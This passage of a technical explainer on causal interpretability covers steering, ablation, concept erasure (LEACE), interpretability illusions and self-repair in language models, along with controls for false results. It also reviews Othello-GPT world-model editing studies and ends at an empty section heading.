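In the second sample, rain predicts the label more reliably than the noisy wetness component does, so the discriminant gives rain more weight. The resulting probe works well on those texts but is unsuitable for this experiment. Breaking the correlation in B's training texts therefore matters more than the choice of formula.

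Clamping B involves both reading and writing, so it calls for both directions. The probe w should measure B's score, but the change to the hidden state should run along the pattern p:

h' = h + ((c − w·h) / (w·p)) p,

where c is the score from the unsteered run. The numbers from the truth example show the difference, if B now has w = (0.25, 4) and p = (1, 1). Suppose steering A has shifted B by (1, 1), which raises its score by 4.25. Editing along p subtracts (1, 1) and undoes the shift completely. Editing along w restores the same score but subtracts only (0.07, 1.06), leaving 93% of the shift in the first number. Later layers could still use that remainder, and the experiment would then underestimate how much of A's effect passes through B.

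## False results and the controls that expose them

Experiments can give false results even when the directions for A and B are well chosen. Strong steering can change an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and later layers can compensate for an ablation, making it seem to have no effect. These errors have different causes, so they need different controls.

### Effective pushes along unused directions

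Steering can show that a change along a direction is sufficient to alter behaviour, but not that the component along that direction is necessary, meaning that removing it would also alter the behaviour. In the verb-agreement example, a push along (0.86, 0.51) switched the verb, although the model used only the grammatical number of the nearest noun.

Ablation gives a different result. Across the four sentences, the output readouts were 3, −3, 3 and −3. Removing the component along (0.86, 0.51) changes them to 0.9, −3.5, 3.5 and −0.9, so the model still chooses the same verb as before in each sentence. Ablating along (0, 1), the direction the model uses, changes all four to 0, so the model no longer prefers either verb.

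Steering hides a misaligned direction because the experimenter can push harder. If the steering direction lies at an angle θ to the one the model uses, a push of size α moves the hidden state by α cos θ along the model's direction, so a larger α makes up for a poor angle. Ablation has no strength to adjust, and it removes only a share cos²θ of the component along the model's direction if the rest of the hidden state is unrelated to that component. With a cosine of 0.3, a push 3.3 times as strong moves the component as far as a push along the right direction would, but ablation removes only 9% of it.

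In April 2026 an independent researcher compared using a direction to detect a behaviour, to steer it, and to "silence" it by ablation, testing refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. Steering reportedly worked in every case, but whether silencing worked depended on the model and on how the researcher had found the direction. In Gemma-2, ablating the logistic-regression direction reduced refusals, while ablating the mean-difference direction raised them by 3 percentage points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the mean-difference direction worked, but ablating the logistic-regression direction had no effect.

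The proposed explanation for Gemma-2 is that the mean difference combined the causal direction with a confound, such as prompt formality, and that ablation mostly removed the confound. When the researcher removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and recomputed the mean difference, ablating the new direction cut refusals by 17 points.

Three claims in this work need caution. The researcher reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but the results table lists 0.49, no better than chance, for the mean difference in Mistral. The researcher also proposes using the plain mean difference instead of the corrected one when their cosine similarity is at least 0.80. This rule gave the right answer in all 22 cases, but the researcher had fitted the threshold to the same data. Finally, the researcher goes too far in treating silencing as the only proof that a model uses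 a direction. An ablation can fail because the model holds a second copy of the information, and it can succeed by removing something else.

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, had earlier tested directions for gender in GPT-J by patching. He copied the activation's component along a direction from the prompt "but her favorite color is" into "but his favorite color is" and measured how far the probability of "pink" moved. If "pink" has a probability of 0.10 after "her" and 0.02 after "his", a patch that raises the second probability to 0.08 closes 0.06 of the 0.08 gap, a success rate of 75%. Directions from ordinary probes did poorly. A direction optimised to make such patches succeed did well, even on French sentences, but ablating along the gender direction later failed to reduce bias consistently on standard benchmarks, so Fabien lost some confidence in the method.

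### Incomplete and unselective edits

The completeness and selectivity scores described earlier depend on validation probes, which the experimenter trains separately from the probes that guide the intervention. Both scores use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

Suppose an experimenter edits a hidden state to change the subject from singular to plural. After the edit, a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8. The target is 1, so the distance from the target is 0.2 and completeness is 0.8. A second validation probe, for the number of the nearest noun, gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.6 after it. The probability moved by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is 0.73.

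If the aim is to remove the property, the validation probe should end up at 50:50. A result of 70:30 is 0.2 away from that target. The largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 0.6.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* applied these scores to subject-verb agreement in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia. It trained the intervention probes on 40% of the sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and used the rest for testing. It also selected the validation sentences so that the grammatical number of the subject and that of the nearest noun varied independently. Otherwise, a probe for one could have relied on the other and given a false reading of selectivity.

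Every method in the comparison showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. The verb-agreement example suggests why. Moving the subject component by 2 along (0.86, 0.51) also moves the nearest-noun component by 1.2. A weaker push moves the nearest-noun component less, but it also makes the change to the subject component less complete.

More complete and reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour, so a small effect may mean only that the intervention was weak. In the published version of *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. The 2024 preprint found linear interventions more reliable in later layers, so the ranking in those layers seems less secure. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect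 completeness for its own method, HDMI, though another method was more selective on one grammatical task.

Ordinary probes are particularly poor tools for removing a concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe put some weight on other features even when the set-up was designed to favour learning only the concept. Removing the probe's direction therefore also removes part of those features, and may leave much of the concept behind.

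The truth example from the previous section shows the second problem. Editing along the best probe's direction left 93% of the difference in the first number, so a new probe trained after an ablation along that direction would still reach an AUROC of about 0.63, even though the original probe could no longer distinguish the classes. Experimenters should therefore train a new probe after an ablation instead of reusing the old one.

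*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* objects that earlier criticisms of concept removal covered only linear methods and tested whether a model could learn to use the remaining information after fine-tuning, whereas an experimenter wants to know what the existing model uses. The distinction is fair, but an incomplete ablation is still a problem if later layers already use the information it leaves behind.

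### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) removes everything a linear probe could detect about a concept. It makes the covariance between the hidden state and the concept's label zero. For a concept with two classes, this means both classes have the same average hidden state. No linear probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) that achieves this.

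With two classes, LEACE is the two-direction clamp from the previous section, which measures with the discriminant and edits along the mean difference, with c set to the average score. In the truth example, its average squared change is 0.97. Clamping along the mean difference alone, again at the average, would also make the class averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2.63. If the experimenter knows the label of every text, a version called Oracle LEACE makes an even smaller edit. When the classes are the same size, it subtracts (0.5, 0.5) from every true statement and adds (0.5, 0.5) to every false one.

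LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot recover the erased information. Suppose one component of the activation is 1 or −1, equally often, for true statements and always 0 for false ones. The component averages 0 in both classes, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet squaring it separates the classes perfectly. Later transformer layers are nonlinear and could do something similar.

Even a linear score can remain informative by some measures, because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, equal averages don't force every AUROC to 0.5. If three true statements score −2, 1 and 1 and all false ones score 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67. LEACE also estimates its averages and covariances from a sample, so its guarantee holds on new texts only to the extent that those estimates fit them.

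LEACE removes whatever correlates with the concept, which is a more serious problem for tests of use. When the subject and the nearest noun have the same number in 80% of the verb-agreement sentences, erasing the subject's number turns the hidden state (a, b) into (0, b − 0.6a). For "The keys to the cabinets", the output readout falls from 3 to 1.2, although the model doesn't use the subject's number. Fitting LEACE on sentences in which the two numbers vary independently would leave b unchanged.

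The experimenter must also measure the right thing after an erasure. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, using RLACE, which searches for the projection that most hinders linear probes. In Qwen2-7B, this reduced the detection AUROC from 0.908 to 0.505. An older method, which removes one probe's direction after another, still left an AUROC of 0.75 after 32 rounds.

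Cho and colleagues show only that linear probes need the direction to detect correct answers, though they conclude that the direction is necessary. To test whether the model needs it, an experimenter has to let the model finish its run from the edited states and check its answers.

### Dormant pathways

Copying a component from one run to another can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls this an interpretability illusion. It requires a direction with two parts. One part differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The other part is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on real inputs but would affect the output if changed.

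In a small example network, the input is a number x and the three hidden values are H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x. Only H3 carries x to the output, which is 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3 = x.

An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). The two states differ by 4/√2 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so patching the second into the first along this direction adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the direction carried x. But H1 is disconnected from the output, and H2 is 0 on every real input. The patch changes the output only because it turns the difference in H1 into a nonzero value of H2.

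Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, the model names "Mary" as the recipient, partly by using information about which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to look for directions that carry this positional information. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. In the table, a 100% decrease in the logit difference means the patch removes the model's average preference for the right name.

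| What they patched at layer 8 | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction inside the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations inside the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| All of the hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthened the original preference. If the block carried the positional information, patching all of it should have worked at least roughly as well as patching one direction within it. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the hidden state less prone to the problem, and the direction they found there had a large effect.

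Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that information in a network is often spread over many units, and that some of its natural variation will lie in directions that don't affect the next step. A good direction may therefore also have a disconnected part.

The main example is H3, the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is right. It is the sum of a part that the output weights map to zero, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the whole direction gives 5, but patching along the second part alone gives 1.8. The test for illusions compares these two results, so it would reject the right direction.

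This objection depends on how the test scales the second part. Wu and colleagues leave its length below 1. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it, and claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. In this example, rescaling has the opposite effect. The output becomes 5 for H3, so the right direction passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction, and splitting either the right or the misleading direction gives the same second part. The comparison is therefore uninformative in this small network with either scaling.

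Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 performs the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They report reaching about 85% in their own searches on other tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that the feed-forward direction would have fooled many researchers, but its 46.7% effect on the logits still needs an explanation.

For a test of use, whether the model relies on the same pathway with ordinary inputs matters more than what the effect is called. Researchers can check this directly by measuring how much each part of the direction varies across real texts and avoiding parts that barely vary. Unlike directions trained on the output, plain mean differences have some protection against including such parts. In the small network, the mean difference between large and small inputs is proportional to (1, 0, 1), so it has no H2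 component.

### Probe scores on steered states

A probe for B is trained on natural hidden states. Its training labels do little to constrain its weights along directions in which those states hardly vary, and steering can move a later state far along such a direction.

A probe can be almost perfect on held-out texts and still give a false result under steering. Suppose the training states have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along a direction that has nothing to do with wet roads. A probe weight of 0.5 on that direction adds noise of just 0.05 to the scores, so training barely penalises it. If steering towards rain moves the later state by 6 along that direction, the wet-road score rises by 3. Unlike geometric leakage, this error can occur without any overlap between the probe and v_A.

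Experiments with new kinds of text give indirect evidence of how badly a probe can fail. Cho and colleagues trained probes to identify correct answers on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval. The AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes usually ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98 or more. Each dataset had a usable direction, but the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of magnitude 0.08.

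A detector's performance can depend on who wrote the answer. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 when the experimenters supplied the answers and 0.688 when the model generated them. High held-out accuracy on one kind of hidden state therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another. Steered states may differ from training states in other ways, so these figures don't predict the size of the error in a combined test.

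One control is to test the probe for B (wet road) while steering A (rain). The experimenter runs the model on labelled wet-road and dry-road texts with the same push towards rain and checks whether the probe still separates them. This check should include accuracy at the original threshold, which would reveal a shift that raises every score by 3. Such a shift leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves the ranking. The texts should state the road's condition explicitly so that the push doesn't change the right answer.

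Comparing steering with an ordinary change in the prompt also helps. If replacing "It was dry all night" with "It rained all night" raises B's score by 1.5, a steering effect of similar size is plausible, whereas a rise of 12 from steering suggests that the model is in an unnatural state. The experimenter can then ask the steered model whether the road is wet and measure the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". This test doesn't depend on B's fitted probe. But steering might raise the "yes" logit directly, so some questions should be worded so that "no" means the road is wet.

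### Self-repair

Later layers may compensate for an ablation, which makes a necessary component look unnecessary. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text. Later components partly restored the lost effect. The degree of restoration varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the later components overcorrected, moving the output in the opposite direction from the one expected after losing the head.

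One mechanism of self-repair is the normalisation step before the output. Suppose a model divides the hidden state (3, 4) by its length, 5, and adds the two results to get a readout of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Ablating the first component should lower the readout by 0.6. But the remaining state, (0, 4), has length 4, so the readout is 1.0. It falls by only 0.4 because dividing by a smaller length increases the contribution of the remaining component. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contribute to self-repair through what they call anti-erasure.

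*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar response to larger damage. Knocking out one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. The paper leaves open whether the same happens for individual features. The closest evidence is the recovery of part-of-speech information in BERT's later layers. Some directional ablations therefore probably also underestimate how much a model normally uses a component, but head and layer ablations cannot show by how much.

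The simplest control is to probe for the ablated variable at every later layer. If it returns, the experimenter can repeat the ablation there. Dividing the edited state by the length from the original run shows how much of the repair comes from normalisation. In the example, this gives a readout of 4/5 = 0.8 and recovers the full fall of 0.6.

### Effects that do not add up

Testing one component at a time can also miss effects that require two components together. Suppose the readout is 5ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1. Starting from a = b = 0, setting only one of them to 1 changes nothing, while setting both to 1 raises the readout by 5. An experimenter who changed only a would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

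In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found such an interaction in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They ran the models on instructions such as "state whether or not it can fly", followed by the name of an animal. They saved the hidden states at the last token of the instruction and inserted them into runs where a filler token replaced the instruction. Inserting the states from two layers at once often helped the right answer more than the sum of the effects of inserting each layer's state alone.

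A linear probe could still identify the task from these hidden states with more than 98% accuracy. A linear probe can therefore read a concept easily even when the concept's effects on later computation are far from additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that the early states determine which later computations process the animal's name.

Two choices in the experiment probably exaggerate the interaction. First, the main measure was the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which is nonlinear. If each patch alone moves the answer from tenth to fourth place, the measure rises by 0.15, but if both together move it from tenth to first, the measure rises by 0.9. Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the answer's logit, which is more persuasive. Second, they ran their significance tests on the ten best combinations for each task, and choosing pairs with large joint effects favours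 pairs whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

To detect an interaction, an experimenter needs four runs: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. The interaction is the readout with both changes, minus the two single-change readouts, plus the readout with neither. In the example, it is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5. If the interaction is large, it makes little sense to divide A's effect into a share that passes through B and a share that doesn't, because the shares depend on which change the experimenter makes first.

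### Averages that hide opposite effects

Steering can have a positive average effect even when it shifts the model's answers to many prompts in the wrong direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference steering at the 13th layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun used 250 examples to compute each direction and 500 to test it, and repeated the experiment with seven ways of writing the training prompts.

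All seven directions raised the average logit difference between the desired and undesired answers. Yet the difference fell on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the type of training prompt. The share for individual sets of questions ranged from 3% to 50%. Changing the training prompts hardly helped. The directions had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but question sets that were hard to steer with one were mostly hard to steer with the others.

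Braun found two properties of the training data that predicted reliable steering. The first is how closely the difference between each pair of hidden states matches the average difference in direction. When the individual differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average for the sets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The second property is how well the two classes separate along the average difference.

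This is compatible with the finding that the best direction for reading is often a poor one for steering, because Sadeghi and Becker compared several directions for the same concept, while Braun compared different concepts along directions found in the same way. Braun's predictors are useful for deciding in advance which concepts to test, although the evidence comes from one layer of one fairly old model.

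Averages can mislead in a combined test. Suppose steering towards rain raises only B's score by 2 in half of the prompts, and only the output readout by 2 in the other half. Both averages rise by 1, which looks like an effect passing through B, but no prompt shows both changes. The experimenter should report the share of prompts in which each measure rises or falls, and check whether B and the output change in the same prompts. Even a strong match doesn't prove that B caused the output to change, because prompts may differ in how strongly they respond to A, so the experimenter still needs to clamp B.

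### Random and other comparison directions

Almost any strong enough change to a model's activations will change its output. Repeating the experiment along a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone. Cho and colleagues ran this control in their steering experiment.

One study computed a direction for correct answers from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the strongest push away from correctness to the strongest push towards it cut the error rate by 9.1 percentage points, from about 61% to 52%, compared with 56% without steering. A random direction changed the result by −0.8 points and a direction perpendicular to the learned one changed it by −0.3, neither significantly different from zero.

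The table gives the same comparison for all six models. Positive numbers mean fewer errors at the positive end of the range.

| Model | Learned direction | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

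The two Qwen models show a clear effect, and their controls have almost none. The result for Gemma is much weaker, because the orthogonal push changed the error rate by more than the learned push did. Cho and colleagues subtract the orthogonal effect from the learned effect and report a difference of 7.3 points for Gemma, but most of that difference comes from the control. With 617 questions, the difference between two independent error rates near 0.57 has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is as large as Gemma's learned effect.

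The orthogonal control also adds little to the random one. Cho and colleagues made it by removing the part of the random vector that lay along the learned direction. In Qwen2-7B, with 3,584 dimensions, that part is typically less than 2% of the vector's length, so the two controls are nearly identical. Several independent random directions would better show how much the effect normally varies. The scoring is also rough because it counts an answer as correct when it shares more words with the reference correct answers than with the incorrect ones.

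A random direction is also a weak control. Shafran and Geva found that only a few dozen directions account for most of a model's sensitivity, and a random vector barely overlaps with them. A stricter control derives a direction from the same training texts with shuffled labels, so that it reflects natural variation unrelated to the concept. The mean difference for another concept, such as whether it is daytime, is stricter still. If steering towards daytime raises the wet-road score as much as steering towards rain does, the result provides little evidence about rain. The pushes being compared should have equal side effects on neutral text, not just equal length.

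### A checklist for a combined test

| Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Ablate A's direction as well as pushing along it | The push works along a direction that the model doesn't normally use |
| Measure A and unrelated variables with separately trained probes at the steered layer | The intervention is incomplete or unselective |
| Fit erasers on texts where A varies independently of related variables | The erasure removes a correlated variable |
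| Measure how much each part of a direction varies in real texts | The effect passes through a dormant pathway |
| Test B's probe on labelled texts while steering A | B's score has lost its usual meaning |
| Probe for the ablated variable again at later layers | Later layers have repaired the ablation |
| Make two changes separately and together | The effect depends on an interaction |
| Report changes in B and the output for each prompt | The averages combine opposite or unrelated effects |
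| Push along random, shuffled-label and unrelated-concept directions | Any similar disturbance would have the same effect |

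## Tests on board games and spatial scenes

In board games, a short program can work out the true position from the list of moves, which gives exact labels for probes. The rules also determine which moves are legal after any change to the position, which gives an exact standard for judging the effect of steering. No such standard exists for how much more likely "slowly" should become when an experimenter steers a model towards rain.

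### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if C4 is empty, D4 holds a white disc and E4 holds a black one, black can play at C4 because this traps the disc on D4. If an experimenter changes D4 to black in the model's internal representation of the board, C4 should become illegal unless black can trap discs along another line from there.

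Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had eight layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, and its only input was the sequence of moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised sequences can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

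Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the minimum of 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer mislabelled only 1.7% at the model's seventh layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the last token's hidden state in small steps until the non-linear probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this at every layer from four to eight. They then compared the model's top N moves with the N moves that were legal on the edited board, and counted both wrong and missing moves. For example, if C4, D3 and E6 are legal and the model's top three are C4, D3 and F5, there are two errors because F5 is wrong and E6 is missing.

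The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on these impossible boards are stronger evidence, since the model could not have learned from its training games which moves follow them.

Li and colleagues also probed the board again after their edits. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit at later layers. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probed board changed but the predicted moves still matched the old board, because too few layers remained to recompute them. In the outcome table for combined tests, this result would look like a model that infers the board without using it.

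### From "black" to "mine"

In March 2023, Nanda explained in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and its hidden states encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. For black discs, m is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so it averages about zero. The same is true of white discs, so a linear probe for colour finds almost no difference between the two. A non-linear probe can combine m and t to recover the colour, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probes did this.

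Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes were at best 75.0% accurate, about what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy reached 99.6%.

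Nanda and colleagues could then steer the model by vector addition alone. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and in many cases subtracting it made the model treat such a disc as unflipped.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
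| Non-linear edit, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Non-linear edit, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Board edits after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtracting the "flipped" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Ordinary probe directions steered poorly on AxBench, so their success here is unusual. It probably helped that Nanda and colleagues could generate as many labelled games as they needed.

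Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about move 30, the model's top moves were often all correct at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. This suggests that the model uses a shortcut late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the model was still using it.

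### Which layers and positions respond

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited the model's hidden state one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the model on one, and changed the hidden state to match the board after the other. If the edit worked, the logits would resemble those from a run on the other move.

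Across 50 games, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect at the last two layers, even though linear probes there were 99.5% accurate, probably because the model has already worked out the moves from the board by then. A 2025 study, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, supports this. It found that the neurons that check whether a move traps any discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026).

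Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in the game the model may rely only on surface statistics, meaning correlations between moves. The late-game edits by Nanda and colleagues count against this. Those edits changed every layer, while Hazineh and colleagues changed only one, so the weak late-game effects they found may partly reflect later layers undoing the edit.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained a model with only one layer. Its moves were legal about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from its activations, but editing the board encoded there did not change its moves. They conclude that shallow models encode the board without using it. But as with the edits to BERT's final hidden state, the model might have used the information before the edit.

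### Changing whose turn it is

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a model with the same architecture on 5 million random games, fitted linear probes at each layer, and then steered one variable and read another. Adding a square's direction at a single layer was often enough to produce nearly perfect moves for the edited board.

Reading the board with probes after an edit can reveal unintended changes. In one case, changing the corner disc A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves in that position, but the model gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The probes showed that the edit had also turned the neighbouring disc B2 black, and the model's moves were correct for that board. Without the probes, the model would have seemed to use the board badly.

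Baldwin then steered the model's representation of whose turn it was. The turn usually follows from the number of moves played, but a player with no legal move must pass, so counting moves alone isn't enough. Linear probes for the turn were more than 99% accurate. In one position with white to move, Baldwin added the "black to play" direction after layer 1 and read the board at every later layer.

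The correct result is easy to calculate. The discs keep their colours, but "mine" and "theirs" should swap for every disc, and the model should predict black's legal moves.

The probed board did not change immediately, which suggests little geometric leakage. Over the middle layers it changed to fit the new turn, with some mistakes. The model gave high probability to nearly the right set of moves, plus two illegal ones, which Baldwin links to the mistakes in the board. If the turn had affected the board and the moves separately, there would be no reason to expect the two sets of mistakes to match. When Baldwin steered only after layer 3, the model still largely rebuilt the board for the other player.

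This is good evidence that the turn affects the moves through the model's representation of the board, but it comes from individual positions, and Baldwin did not hold that representation at its unsteered values. Doing so should remove nearly all of steering's effect on the moves, because under the rules, a model that has labelled every disc "mine" or "theirs" no longer needs information about who is playing black.

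Baldwin also measured the average error over many positions. Steering the turn after layer 1 worked poorly during the first few moves but consistently later in the game. Players almost never pass at the start of a game, so an early position with the wrong player to move is probably unlike anything in the training data. Changing the turn at later layers required stronger steering, as one would expect if the model uses the turn mainly to compute the board.

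### A feature that resisted steering

Baldwin next trained a model on games with an artificial feature, "player type". In each game the players favoured one corner, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy.

By steering towards a different corner, Baldwin sometimes made a move near that corner the most likely one, but the move that was most likely before steering remained more likely than the other legal moves. No steering strength fully shifted a preference from the top left to the bottom right, and very strong steering made all moves, legal or illegal, about equally likely.

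Two other results help explain the failure. First, probes for player type reached 93% even on the original model, which was trained only on random games. Discs accumulate in the favoured corner, so a probe can infer the player type from the board. Second, steering the player type changed the probed board immediately, and later layers restored it. Steering along the turn direction did not have this immediate effect.

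The player-type direction therefore probably contained a lot of information about where the discs were. The model may also lack a separate variable for player type and choose the favoured move directly from the board. The 99% accuracy doesn't show whether the model has such a variable, and neither does the failed steering, because a direction with less information about the discs might have worked.

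### Changing which game the model plays

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on two games at once. NoMidFlip has the same rule for legal moves as ordinary Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In DelFlank, a move must be next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear. Some sequences of moves are legal in two games but lead to different boards, so the model has to allow for both.

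Chawla and colleagues steered the identity of the game and measured both the predicted moves and the probed board. For NoMidFlip, steering at layer 5 increased the probability of moves that fit its rules, but probe accuracy for its board hardly changed, even on squares where the two games differed.

The two games have the same rule for legal moves, so their moves can differ only because their boards differ, even though the game at first seems to affect the moves without involving the board. Chawla and colleagues propose that the model keeps information about both boards, and that the identity of the game determines how much each one counts. Steering would then change how the model uses the board without changing the board itself. When steering changes the output but not the probe score, the experimenter should therefore also consider this explanation. Clamping the board's score would not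 reveal such a change in use, since steering barely changes that score.

The result was different for DelFlank, where shared sequences are so rare that the model treats them as ordinary Othello. A probe for the DelFlank board at layer 5 was only 67.1% accurate on these sequences, but steering towards DelFlank after layer 2 raised its accuracy to 77.4%. Steering at layers 2 and 3 also improved predictions of DelFlank moves, achieving about 75% of the largest possible improvement early in the game and about 30% by move 30. Steering at layer 5 had essentially no effect on move predictions.

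An early push therefore changed both the board and the moves. Some of the effect on the moves may not have passed through the board, because DelFlank also has a different rule for legal moves. The model could switch to that rule while still using the old board.

Chawla and colleagues steered the components that seemed to identify the game as ordinary Othello or NoMidFlip. Looking only at moves legal in one game but not the other, they measured the share of probability that went to ordinary Othello moves. This share was 0.48 without steering, rose to 0.68 when they steered towards ordinary Othello, and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. As a stricter control than a random direction, they also steered another attention head in the same layer along its own learned direction, which left the share unchanged.

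### What later work confirms and qualifies

The main finding has held up well. Chawla and colleagues used linear probes to read the board in all their games, and directions from one game's probes edited another game's board almost as well as directions from that game's own probes. They also cite *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) as a replication across architectures and training set-ups. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) again tests board edits by their effect on legal moves, and combines several edits by adding their vectors.

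Experiments with chess models gave similar results. Before Othello-GPT, Toshniwal and colleagues had trained a language model on chess games and found that it predicted legal moves accurately, but they did not examine its hidden states. Cao and colleagues report that later researchers used linear probes to read the board from chess-playing models, and changed the next move by editing the model's representation of the board.

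The near-perfect edits come from models trained on random Othello games, which cover far more unusual positions than championship games. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and others on a model trained on championship games. It could predict a move after one opening but not after another opening that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games. Earlier results from Li and colleagues also suggested a difference, since their best non-linear probe mislabelled 9.4% of squares in a championship-trained model.

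Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal move. They did not steer along the probes' directions, so the probes show only that the information is present.

### How far the results carry over

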